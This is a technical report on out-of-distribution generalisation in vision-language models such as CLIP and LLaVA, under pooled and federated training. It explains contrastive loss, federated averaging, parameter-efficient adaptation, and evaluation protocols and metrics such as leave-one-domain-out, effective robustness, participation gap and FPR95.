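# Out-of-distribution generalisation in vision-language models, with pooled data and in federated training

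## The models, the shifts and how federated training works

A vision-language model is a neural network that learns from images and text together. People use these models to sort photographs, search image collections and answer questions about a picture. Their accuracy is usually highest on data that resemble the training data and often falls on data from another source or in another style. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is the ability to stay accurate on this unfamiliar data.

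In federated learning, many clients, such as hospitals or phones, improve one shared model while each keeps its own data. They send only model updates to a central server, which combines them. Out-of-distribution generalisation is harder in this setting because nobody can look at all the training data at once, and each client's data have their own peculiarities.

This report covers two families of vision-language model. A contrastive model maps images and texts into one embedding space and classifies an image by its nearest text. A multimodal language model takes images and text as input and answers in text.

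### How a contrastive model learns and classifies

The best-known contrastive model is OpenAI's CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text. They had first trained a network to predict each caption word for word, but it learned slowly. A simpler model that predicted only which words a caption contains, regardless of order, learned to recognise objects three times as fast. Replacing that task with predicting which caption goes with which image made training another four times as efficient.

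CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and texts into vectors. A linear projection gives both vectors the same number of dimensions, and normalisation scales each to length 1. The dot product of an image vector $z$ and a text vector $w$ is then their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Training runs on batches of $N$ pairs. Each batch gives $N \times N$ similarities, of which $N$ belong to true pairs and $N^2 - N$ to mismatched ones. The loss has one part for each direction:

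$$\mathcal{L}_{I \to T} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot w_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(z_i \cdot w_j/\tau)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{T \to I} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(w_i \cdot z_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(w_i \cdot z_j/\tau)}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathcal{L}_{I \to T} + \mathcal{L}_{T \to I}\right)$$

The first part treats each image as a multiple-choice question with the $N$ texts as options. The second part does the same for each text, with the $N$ images as options. The loss falls when the similarity of a true pair rises relative to that of the mismatched pairs in the same batch. A larger batch makes the task harder because it contains more mismatched pairs; Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the loss. CLIP learns $\tau$ during training,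 starting from 0.07, and the team kept it from falling below 0.01 to prevent unstable training.

The same model can classify images with no further training, which is what "zero-shot" means. The user writes one text per class, commonly from the template "A photo of a {label}." The text encoder turns each text into a vector, and the model predicts the class whose vector is nearest to the image's vector. Suppose the image is a photograph of a cow and there are three classes. The similarities below are invented, and $\tau$ is 0.01.

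| Class text | Cosine similarity | Similarity divided by τ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photo of a cow. | 0.27 | 27 | 87.6% |
| A photo of a horse. | 0.25 | 25 | 11.8% |
| A photo of a camel. | 0.22 | 22 | 0.6% |

The softmax computes each probability by taking the exponential of the number in the third column and dividing it by the sum of all three exponentials. A gap of only 0.02 in similarity becomes a confident answer. At a temperature of 0.07, the same image would still be classified as a cow, but with a probability of only 45%.

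The text encoder in effect produces the classifier from the class names. A user can therefore change the classes by typing new names, but the wording matters. The bare word "boxer", for example, could mean a dog or an athlete. On ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using the template instead of bare class names raised accuracy by 1.3 points, and combining 80 different templates added another 3.5. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% there, matching the original ResNet-50, a conventional classifier trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet photographs. It also lost less accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image than conventional classifiers with equal ImageNet accuracy, though the reason is open to dispute.

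### How a multimodal language model is built

A multimodal language model usually consists of an image encoder, a connector and a language model (Oh, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts*). LLaVA is a simple, openly available example. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built it from CLIP's image encoder and the language model Vicuna. Their connector was a single matrix that converts each image feature into a vector of the size Vicuna uses for a piece of text, so the image enters the language model like a run of extra words. They trained in two stages, both of which raised the probability of the correct answer piece by piece, given the image and the question. The first stage used 595,000 images with captions and changed only the connector. The second changed both the connector and the language model, using 158,000 samples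 of instructions with answers that a text-only model had written from captions and object positions. The image encoder stayed frozen throughout, so any detail that its features leave out never reaches the language model. Researchers still use this two-stage recipe. For example, *ViCA* (2026) follows the version from LLaVA's successor, LLaVA-1.5, with 665,000 samples in the second stage.

### Covariate shift, semantic shift and label skew

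Under covariate shift, the images look different but the classes and their meaning stay the same. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) writes this as $P_{tr}(x) \neq P_{te}(x)$ while $P_{tr}(y \mid x) = P_{te}(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is an image, $y$ is its label, and "tr" and "te" stand for training and test. A model faces covariate shift if it learned cows from photographs and is then given a pencil sketch of a cow. In the worked example, the sketch might lower the similarity to the cow text from 0.27 to 0.24 and leave the other two similarities unchanged. The classifier would then answer "horse", with a probability of 71%.

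Semantic shift introduces classes that the task does not contain. If the cow, horse and camel classifier is given a photograph of a tractor, its softmax still has to divide 100% of the probability among the three animals, so it labels the tractor as one of them, possibly with high confidence. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, explains that covariate shift mostly tests generalisation, because a correct answer exists, whereas under semantic shift the model should make no prediction.

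This distinction is slightly less clear for contrastive models, because adding the text "A photo of a tractor." makes tractors a class of the task. *CLIPood* (2023), a method for adapting CLIP, therefore requires the adapted model to name classes that were missing from the adaptation data, and allows new classes and new styles to appear together.

Label skew means that clients hold the classes in different proportions, or hold different classes altogether. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, gives the example of kangaroos, which live only in Australia or in zoos. A client in Sydney may have hundreds of kangaroo photographs and a client in Oslo none, even though a kangaroo would look the same in either city. Formally, $P_i(y)$, the distribution of classes at client $i$, varies between clients while $P(x \mid y)$ does not.

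The survey lists several other ways in which clients differ:

- Clients can hold different-looking inputs under the same labelling rule. People who write the same word differ in slant and stroke width, which is covariate shift between clients.
- One label can cover different sights. Parked cars in winter have snow on them only in some places. The survey files this separately, but for an image classifier it is also covariate shift, provided that a snowy car still counts as a car.
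- Clients can attach different labels to the same input. No single model can satisfy both of them, and the survey suggests that some personalisation (fitting part of the model to one client) may then be essential.
- Some clients simply have far more data than others.

Real federations probably mix all of these. For multimodal language models, the question can shift as well as the image. Oh and colleagues distinguish visual shifts, text shifts and joint shifts. They produced text shifts by translating English questions into languages such as Hindi and Korean while keeping the images the same.

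### Out-of-distribution with respect to what

All these definitions compare new data with earlier data, so "out-of-distribution" means little unless we specify the earlier data. In federated work, the earlier data could be at least three things: one client's data, the data of all participating clients, or the pretraining data.

A drawing of a kangaroo is new to the client in Oslo in both class and style. But the federation has already seen such drawings if the client in Sydney holds some, and a model pretrained on hundreds of millions of web images almost certainly has too. The reverse could be true of a scan from an experimental medical device, because the hospital that owns the device has thousands of such scans while the pretraining data may contain none.

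The choice of reference has already caused confusion about CLIP. Researchers had long tested robustness on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, which contain sketches, paintings and similar renditions. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) points out that these sets were designed with ImageNet as the reference. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues counted the renditions in the training sets. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand, trained classifiers to tell photographs from renditions, and ran these over ImageNet and over LAION-200M, a version of a public web collection with near-duplicates removed. Renditions make up at least 7.9% of LAION-200M, about 16 million images, and at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set, roughly 5,000 images. Both figures are lower bounds because the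 team set the classifiers to count only the clearest cases. Sketches are therefore much less unusual for a contrastive model trained on LAION than for a model trained on ImageNet.

The pretraining data are often not available for such a count. Lin and colleagues note that most mainstream vision-language models are closed, or open only in their weights. Researchers therefore measure shift from data they can inspect. *CLIPood* uses the adaptation data, and Oh and colleagues use the instruction-tuning data. Both choices are sensible, but neither can establish that an image was new to the pretrained model.

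*What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?* (Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between new data from a client that took part in training and data from a client that did not. A model can do well on the first and poorly on the second. *Generalization in Federated Learning* (2025) makes the same distinction in its theoretical analysis.

### One round of federated averaging

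The standard way to combine the clients' work is federated averaging (FedAvg), from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Let client $k$ hold $n_k$ examples, let $n$ be the total over the clients taking part, and let $F_k(w)$ be the average loss of a model with weights $w$ on client $k$'s data. The aim is a small value of

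$$f(w) = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} F_k(w),$$

which is the ordinary average loss over everybody's examples. One round $t$ goes like this:

1. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current weights $w_t$.
2. Each client trains its copy on its own data, in small batches and for one or more passes. Every step is $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where $b$ is a batch, $\ell$ the loss and $\eta$ the step size. The client then returns its new weights $w_{t+1}^k$.
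3. The server averages what comes back, weighting each client by its number of examples:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Suppose three clients have 600, 300 and 100 examples, and after local training one weight is 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 on their respective copies. Averaging these values in proportion to each client's number of examples gives a new shared value of 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.37, whereas a plain average would give 0.57. The largest client has the most influence on the shared value, and this includes the influence of whatever is peculiar to its data.

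If every client took part and made just one step on all its data, the average would equal one step of ordinary gradient descent on the pooled data. In FedAvg, clients instead make many local steps between rounds, which breaks this equality but saves communication. In the experiments of McMahan and colleagues, the extra local steps cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

Averaging the weights of separately trained networks can work if the networks start from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues trained two small digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images. The average was a bad model when the networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. This is why every round of FedAvg begins from a common copy. Clients that adapt the same pretrained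 model already have a common start in the first round. However, both sets of images were random samples from one source, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well averaging works for clients whose data differ.

### What clients of a large model train

McMahan and colleagues assumed that phones upload at 1 megabyte per second or less. The text encoder of the base-size CLIP has 63 million weights, which take up about 250 megabytes at four bytes each. Uploading them would take about four minutes in every round, even at the top speed. A LLaVA model with seven billion weights would take nearly four hours at two bytes each. Hospitals have faster connections than phones had in 2016, but *TOFA* (2025) still names communication and computation as serious obstacles to using vision-language models in federated learning. Most clients therefore freeze the pretrained weights and train a small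 number of added ones.

**Prompts** are extra input vectors. Instead of the words "A photo of a", the text encoder receives trainable vectors followed by the class name, $[v_1, v_2, \ldots, v_L, \text{CLASS}]$, and training adjusts only $v_1$ to $v_L$. The image encoder can also take trainable vectors, alongside the pieces of the image. In *An Empirical Study of Federated Prompt Learning for Vision Language Model*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used 16 vectors, which is 8,192 numbers, or 33 kilobytes, at the text encoder's width of 512. The server averages the clients' prompts, weighted by sample count, as it would average full model weights. According to *FedIA* (2026), PromptFL introduced this scheme to federated learning.

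**Adapters** are small trainable layers placed between or beside a model's frozen layers. The survey *Foundational Models and Federated Learning* (2025) describes a language model for which clients trained a separate adapter for each language family and the server combined only adapters for the same family.

**Low-rank updates**, usually called LoRA, keep a weight matrix $W$ fixed and add the product of two thin matrices, giving $W + BA$. A 512 × 512 matrix $W$ holds 262,144 numbers. If $B$ is 512 × 8 and $A$ is 8 × 512, the client trains 8,192 numbers, as many as in the prompt above, though in practice it would do this for several matrices. The same survey reports their use in the image or text encoder of a federated vision-language model. They also suit multimodal language models. *SVIT* (2023) ran LLaVA's second training stage both with full training and with low-rank updates.

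Papers most often justify small updates by the bandwidth they save, and *CARE-FL* (2026) is a recent example for multimodal language models. Small updates also help because training all the weights on a narrow dataset can damage what the pretrained model already does well. They do not make the clients' data more alike, however. *CARE-FL* adds a difference between clients that does not arise with text-only models, since some clients may have no data of one kind, such as images.

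The saving in computation is also smaller than the saving in bandwidth. To adjust a text prompt, a client has to run the whole text encoder forwards and then carry the error signal back through it to the input vectors. It also needs a machine that can hold a full copy of the model. The image encoder requires less computation, because a text prompt does not affect it and the client can compute its image vectors once and store them.

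## Deciding what counts as unseen and what to measure

A hospital that joins an existing federation, a new product type in a shop's catalogue and a photograph that fits no class at all are all unseen cases, and a model that does well on one may fail on another. The test therefore has to follow from the intended use. The procedure is roughly this:

1. Write down what will be new in use: the look of the images, the classes, the whole dataset, the client, or inputs that fit no class.
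2. Hold back data that are new in the same way, and keep them out of all training and tuning.
3. Divide the remaining data among clients, simulating them if there are no real ones.
4. Run the untouched pretrained model on the held-back data.
5. Adapt the model, test it again on the same data, and compare the two results with a measure that suits the use.

An adapted model's scores are hard to interpret without the untouched model's score for comparison. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, text prompts trained by ten simulated clients reached 75% to 77% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. CLIP scored 64.9% without this training, so the federated training added only 10 to 12 points. The baseline also needs good class texts, because running it with bare class names wrongly credits the adaptation with points that templates alone would have added.

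### A new domain

The usual protocol here is leave-one-domain-out. Researchers train on all domains of a dataset but one, test on the one they left out, and repeat this until every domain has had its turn. Three datasets are common:

- PACS contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches.
- Office-Home has 65 classes of object in four domains: art, clip art, product pictures and real-world photographs.
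- DomainNet has six domains (photographs, paintings, sketches, quick drawings, clip art and infographics) with 48,000 to 172,000 images in each.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, ran this protocol on seven datasets, including these three. Ordinary training on the pooled domains averaged 85.7% on PACS, with 97.8% when photographs were the unseen domain and 78.0% when cartoons were. On Office-Home it averaged 67.5% but only 53.4% on clip art, so a team that expects clip art should plan around the lower figure.

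Average accuracy is the share of correct answers over all test images or, as in these results, the mean of the accuracies on each domain. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any group, $\min_g \text{acc}_g$, where a group can be a domain, a client or a combination such as cows on sand. Suppose a test set has 950 images of cows on grass and 50 of cows on sand, and a model recognises 96% of the first group and 40% of the second. Its average accuracy is 93.2%, but its worst-group accuracy is 40%. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) cites evidence that choosing a model by average accuracy can give much worse results than choosing by worst-group accuracy. Measuring worst-group accuracy requires group labels, so a method presented as needing no such labels should not use them for tuning either.

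Tuning can spoil a leave-one-domain-out test. Suppose sketches are the unseen domain in PACS and we have to choose a learning rate. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare three ways of doing so:

- We can set aside some of the photographs, paintings and cartoons and choose the rate that does best on them. This assumes that sketches are fairly similar to the training domains.
- We can leave out each of the three training domains in turn, choose the rate with the best average on the domain left out, and then retrain on all three. This assumes that sketches differ from the training domains about as much as these differ from each other.
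- We can choose the rate that does best on sketches. This is not a valid test, because the sketches are then no longer unseen.

Many papers did not report their selection method, so their models may have been tuned on the test domain. Even results obtained without such tuning cover only a few domains, most of which differ in artistic style. A good score on unseen cartoons is weak evidence that a model will work on images from an unseen hospital scanner. The pretraining data may also have included many cartoons, which the next section discusses.

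### New classes and new datasets

To test on new classes, researchers split a dataset's classes in half, adapt the model on one half and test it on the other by typing in the new class names. Papers on prompt learning commonly do this on ImageNet and on smaller collections of pets, flowers, cars or textures. The result is one accuracy for the old classes and one for the new, and the harmonic mean combines them:

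$$H = \frac{2 \, A_{\text{old}} \, A_{\text{new}}}{A_{\text{old}} + A_{\text{new}}}$$

The harmonic mean lies closer to the lower of the two values, so a large gain on old classes does not easily make up for a loss on new ones. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a model scores 70% on the old classes and 74% on the new before adaptation, and 90% and 56% after. The plain average rises from 72% to 73%, while the harmonic mean falls from 71.9% to 69.0%. It is still best to report both accuracies too, since very different pairs can have the same harmonic mean.

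Under this protocol, researchers usually test the old and new classes separately, and each time the model chooses only among the names of the classes being tested. In use, it will probably have to choose among all the names, and an adapted model may favour the classes it was trained on. A second test with all the names would show whether it does. The old and new classes also come from the same dataset, so the test gives little evidence of how the model handles images that look different.

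Cross-dataset testing goes further. Researchers adapt the model on one dataset, often ImageNet, then test it without further training on several others that have their own class names. This reasonably imitates how people will reuse a model for tasks nobody planned. However, the images and classes change together, so researchers cannot tell which of them caused a drop in accuracy.

Teams that collect their own test set should also check that its images are unusual and not just difficult (because the objects are tiny, for example). Lin and colleagues did this for their benchmark of large vision-language models by comparing the drops in accuracy on their out-of-distribution images with the drops on hard images from COCO, a standard photograph collection. Drops on one set of hard images correlated at over 0.9 with drops on another, but at −0.65 with drops on the out-of-distribution images. The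 models therefore fail differently on the two kinds of image, although this does not prove that the out-of-distribution images were new to them.

### Natural variants of ImageNet

ImageNet has several companion test sets, made of real images and not of digitally altered ones:

- ImageNetV2 is a fresh test set, collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure.
- ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes and shares 113 classes with ImageNet.
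- ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 classes.
- ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches of ImageNet's classes.
- ImageNet-A contains photographs from 200 classes that a ResNet-50 had misclassified.

The protocol is to test a model trained for ordinary ImageNet, or a contrastive model that has not been fine-tuned, on each ImageNet variant. When a variant has fewer classes, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet should be computed over the same classes so that the two numbers are comparable.

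ImageNet-A needs special care because one network, a ResNet-50, determined which images it includes. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found that models less accurate than this ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Rapid gains on ImageNet-A therefore partly reflect how its makers selected the images.

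Artificially blurred or noisy images are much easier to produce than new photographs, but testing on them is a poor substitute for testing on new photographs. Among models that used a robustness technique or extra data, Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between robustness to such corruptions and robustness on ImageNetV2.

### Effective robustness

Models with higher ordinary accuracy usually have higher accuracy under shift as well. If a new method raises both, we cannot tell from the shifted accuracy alone whether it made the model more robust or just better in general. Effective robustness separates the two by subtracting the shifted accuracy that we would expect from a normal model of the same ordinary accuracy:

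$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is the ordinary accuracy of model $f$, $\text{acc}_2$ is its accuracy under shift, and $\beta$ is the expected value. To find $\beta$, researchers take many standard models, plot their shifted accuracy against their ordinary accuracy and fit a line. The line fits best on the logit scale, where $\text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$ is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. With $w$ as the line's slope and $b$ as its intercept, this gives

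$$\text{logit}(\beta(x)) = w \, \text{logit}(x) + b.$$

The logit scale stretches accuracies near 0% and 100%. This makes sense because going from 90% to 95% halves the errors, whereas going from 50% to 55% removes only a tenth of them.

As an example with invented numbers, let $w = 1$ and $b = -0.693$. The shift then halves the odds of a correct answer. A model with 80% ordinary accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, so we expect odds of 2 to 1 under shift, or 66.7% accuracy.

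| Invented model | Ordinary accuracy | Expected under shift | Actual under shift | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 66.7% | 72% | +5.3 points |
| B | 90% | 81.8% | 80% | −1.8 points |

Model A has higher effective robustness, but model B still gets more of the shifted images right, so B is the better choice for use. Effective robustness is mainly useful for judging whether a training method does more than raise accuracy in general.

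The measure comes from the 2020 testbed of Taori and colleagues, who ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. They fitted the line to the 78 models with no special robustness training and no extra data. The fit had an $r^2$ of 1.00 on ImageNetV2 and 0.95 on ObjectNet. Most methods meant to improve robustness left models on or near the line. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but this did not help consistently. On ImageNetV2, one model trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, while another trained on 300 million images had −0.23.

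Taori and colleagues also found that effective robustness can rise while accuracy under shift falls. Networks trained to resist deliberately manipulated images had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points on small changes between video frames. But for the ResNet-50 models, such training and similar measures lowered accuracy under shift by 8.5 points on average. They therefore also report relative robustness, which is the accuracy under shift with the method minus the accuracy under shift without it.

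The testbed predates CLIP, and later work changed how we should read the measure for models like it. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that the result depends on which test set counts as ordinary. With ImageNet in that role, CLIP-style models trained on YFCC, a set of web images with captions, looked more robust than ImageNet classifiers. With a test set drawn from YFCC in that role, the ImageNet classifiers looked more robust. The team's solution was to predict the shifted accuracy from both ordinary accuracies at once:

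$$\text{logit}(\beta(x, y)) = w_x \, \text{logit}(x) + w_y \, \text{logit}(y) + b$$

After this correction, the average effective robustness of models trained on 15 million LAION images fell from 5.96 points to about zero across four ImageNet variants. The models' accuracy on sketches had not changed, but it was what one would expect once their accuracy on LAION-like images was taken into account. The correction requires a test set that matches each model's training data, so it does not work directly for models with private training data, such as OpenAI's CLIP.

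The line itself also fails in some conditions:

- Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022), in *Models Out Of Line*, found that it breaks down for corruptions such as pixelation and random noise.
- *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found a moon-shaped curve in place of a line when the data contain shortcuts.
- *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found that with enough wrong labels in the training data, models with higher ordinary accuracy can have lower accuracy under shift. The normal pattern returned when training stopped before the models had fitted the wrong labels.

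Shortcuts and wrong labels are likely in federated data, so it is wise to plot the models and check the fit first, and to report plain accuracies if the fit is poor.

### Clients that took no part in training

Yuan and colleagues recommend a three-way split for testing on new clients. We first set aside some clients entirely, say 20%. We then hold back some of each remaining client's data, again perhaps 20%, train on the rest, and measure accuracy on all three sets. The out-of-sample gap is the difference in accuracy between the participating clients' training data and their held-back data. The participation gap is the difference in accuracy between that held-back data and the data of the clients we set aside.

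On CIFAR-100, divided into clients with similar-looking images, federated training of a conventional classifier reached 99.8% accuracy on the training data, 57.2% on held-back data from the same clients and 54.2% on new clients. The participation gap was therefore 3.0 points. Training on pooled data gave a participation gap of 4.3 points, so the gap comes from differences between clients, not from federated training itself. A test that holds back only data, or only clients, cannot separate the participation gap from the out-of-sample gap. According to *Generalization in Federated Learning*, most theoretical work has concentrated on the out-of-sample gap.

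When there are few clients, researchers can leave out one at a time, as *FedFA* (2023) did. If each client holds exactly one domain, this is the same as leave-one-domain-out.

Yuan and colleagues found that new clients more often had unusually low accuracies, so the average over new clients is not enough. They suggest reporting the spread, for example as percentiles. The tenth percentile is more stable than the worst client's accuracy, which can mislead when clients have few test images. If 100 clients each have 20 test images and the true accuracy is 80% for all of them, the worst client will probably score 55% or less by chance alone.

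The clients set aside for testing usually come from the same pool as the training clients. Performance on them therefore estimates performance on another client of the same sort, such as one more hospital in the same network, and may be too optimistic an estimate for a hospital in another country.

### Simulated clients

Most researchers do not have real clients and instead divide a public dataset. For label skew they usually draw each client's class mix from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random proportions that add up to 1. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, draw the mix $q$ for each client as

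$$q \sim \text{Dir}(\alpha p),$$

where $p$ is the overall class mix and $\alpha$ controls how closely clients follow it. With a very large $\alpha$ every client has the overall mix, and with $\alpha$ near 0 each client has a single class. They divided CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, among 100 clients with 500 images each. One way to see what $\alpha$ does is to ask how often two images drawn at random from a client's mix have the same class. For ten equal classes the answer is $(\alpha/10 + 1)/(\alpha + 1)$.

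| α | Chance that two images from one client share a class |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 70% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 100 | 11% |

The same $\alpha$ can mean different things in different papers. *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* (2023) draws, separately for each class, the share of images that each client receives. With ten classes, ten clients and $\alpha = 0.5$, this rule would make the chance in the table between 20% and 25% instead of 70%, and the clients would also differ in size. *Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images* (2026) uses $\alpha = 0.5$ for medical images, but we cannot tell from that value how severe the skew is unless we also know the sampling rule.

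It helps to report the skew that actually resulted. *Federated Visual Classification with Real-World Data Distribution* (2020) adds up the absolute differences between each client's class proportions and those of the whole population, then averages these sums over clients, weighted by client size. The result lies between 0 and 2. For a client with only cows, in a population with equal numbers of cows, horses and camels, the distance is 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 ≈ 1.33.

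For domain shift, the simplest simulation gives each client one domain, so that one has only sketches and another only photographs. Wang and colleagues use twice as many clients as domains, which makes eight for Office-Home and twelve for DomainNet. A milder simulation gives each client several domains in different proportions, which is probably closer to a hospital with both old and new scanners. In either case, we must remove a domain from every client before testing on it as unseen.

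Clients simulated by Dirichlet sampling differ in their mix of labels, but real clients can also differ in what each class looks like. A simulated client may hold mostly cats, but its cats are a random sample of all the cats in the dataset. A real client's cats might all come from one street and one camera. Yuan and colleagues split a handwritten digit dataset in two ways, by writer and by Dirichlet sampling. The Dirichlet split had more label skew but almost no participation gap, while the split by writer had a clear one. A method can therefore pass a Dirichlet test without being able to handle new clients.

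Naturally divided data are the best remedy. When none exist, Yuan and colleagues propose using a pretrained network's features to group each class's images by similarity, then building clients from matching groups. This restored the participation gap on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But if the features come from the CLIP model being tested, the clients will differ mainly in ways that CLIP already represents.

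### Inputs of no known class

A model should sometimes decline to classify an image, as when a classifier of cows, horses and camels receives an image of a tractor. To test this, researchers mix test images from the known classes with images from another dataset, after checking that the two share no classes. The model gives each image a score, such as its highest class probability, and accepts those above a threshold.

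FPR95 is the share of foreign images that the model wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the genuine ones. Suppose we have 1,000 genuine images and set the threshold so that 950 of them pass. If 150 of 500 foreign images also pass, FPR95 is 30%. A lower FPR95 is better. The threshold is set using only genuine images, so in federated work it depends on whose images are used. A threshold set on pooled data may reject far more than 5% of the genuine images at a client with an unusual camera.

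*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) points out that a smaller foreign set makes FPR95 less precise but does not bias it. Its set has 655 images, while others have up to 50,000. If the true FPR95 is 50%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points with 655 images and less than half a point with 50,000.

Some detectors learn from examples of foreign data. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) shows that their results are inflated when those examples come from the test dataset. The inflation shrank as the detectors learned from more of the other datasets, and it was still shrinking when the benchmarks ran out of datasets. The test should therefore use foreign datasets that were not used to build the detector, preferably several. Even then, it covers only the kinds of foreign input that people have collected.

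Classification and detection both need measuring, because good classification does not guarantee good detection. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) studied 56 models and found that detection improved with accuracy up to the level of a standard ResNet-50, about 76% on ImageNet, and declined very slightly beyond it.

### From the intended use to the test

Each row of the table assumes a run of the untouched model on the same data.

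| What will be new in use | Protocol | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Known classes in a new style or from a new source | Leave one domain out and tune only on the others | Accuracy on each domain, average and worst |
| Known classes in rare combinations, such as cows on sand | Label the groups in the test set | Worst-group accuracy next to the average |
| New class names for similar images | Adapt on half the classes and test on the other half, then with all names on offer | Old and new accuracy, harmonic mean |
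| A task nobody planned for | Adapt on one dataset and test on several others | Accuracy on each dataset |
| Everyday objects in unfamiliar images | ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A | Accuracy on each; effective robustness if the line fits |
| A client that joins after training | Three-way split with natural clients, or clients grouped by image similarity | Participation gap, tenth percentile across clients |
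| Inputs that fit no class | Add foreign datasets that played no part in building the detector | FPR95 on each, next to ordinary accuracy |

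## Checking what the pretrained model has already seen

CLIP's pretraining data may contain millions of sketches even when the adaptation data contains none. If so, a leave-one-domain-out test on sketches mostly measures whether adaptation preserved what the model learned in pretraining. This is useful to know, but it gives little evidence about how the model will handle images that have no counterpart on the web. The score is therefore hard to interpret without some idea of what the pretraining data contained.

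### CLIP's robustness and the search for copies

In 2021, CLIP's developers tested it on seven sets of natural images that differ from ImageNet, including ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, sketches and other renditions. Conventional classifiers do badly on these sets, and a ResNet-101 made five times as many mistakes on them as on ImageNet. CLIP models that had not trained on ImageNet reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on these sets by up to 75%.

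*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) reports results for two versions of one network, the ResNet-50. The version trained on ImageNet scored 76.1% on ImageNet and 22.2% on ImageNet-Sketch, a gap of 54 points. CLIP's version scored 59.9% and 35.5%, a gap of 24 points. On ImageNetV2, which closely imitates ImageNet, the ImageNet-trained version still scored higher, at 62.7% against 52.6%.

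CLIP's training data may have included the test images, since both came largely from the web. The developers checked 35 datasets for this overlap. They ran a duplicate detector, inspected the matches by hand and set a similarity threshold for each dataset. They then compared CLIP's accuracy on each full test set with its accuracy on the images without a match. The median overlap was 2.2% and the average 3.2%, and nine datasets had no detected overlap. The matches shifted accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points on only seven datasets. The largest increase was 0.6 points, on a set of bird photographs, 12.1% of which had a match.

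An overlap this small could not have had much effect. If 3% of a test set are copies, and the model gets all of these right but only 70% of the other images, its overall accuracy is 70.9%, only 0.9 points too high. A copy also helps only if its caption contains the answer. In a test of guessing the country in which a photograph was taken, 21.5% of the images had a match in the pretraining data, but this added only 0.2 points to accuracy, perhaps because the captions often did not mention the place.

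CLIP's developers could not check how many copies of test images their detector had missed among the 400 million training images. The test images with matches may also have been easier or harder than the rest (in one video dataset, many of the matches were plain black frames). Still, copies seem to explain very little of CLIP's robustness. The analysis did not cover training images that differ from the test images but share their style, and these turned out to matter much more.

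### Which part of the training made CLIP robust

CLIP was trained on more data than earlier classifiers, and on different data. It also used captions instead of labels, a contrastive loss, and text prompts at test time. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined each of these differences separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They measured effective robustness, which is accuracy under distribution shift beyond what ordinary accuracy would predict.

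To isolate the effect of captions, the researchers needed images with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet photographs came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. They trained one network on the captions with CLIP's method, and another with the same image encoder on the class labels. Both had about the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

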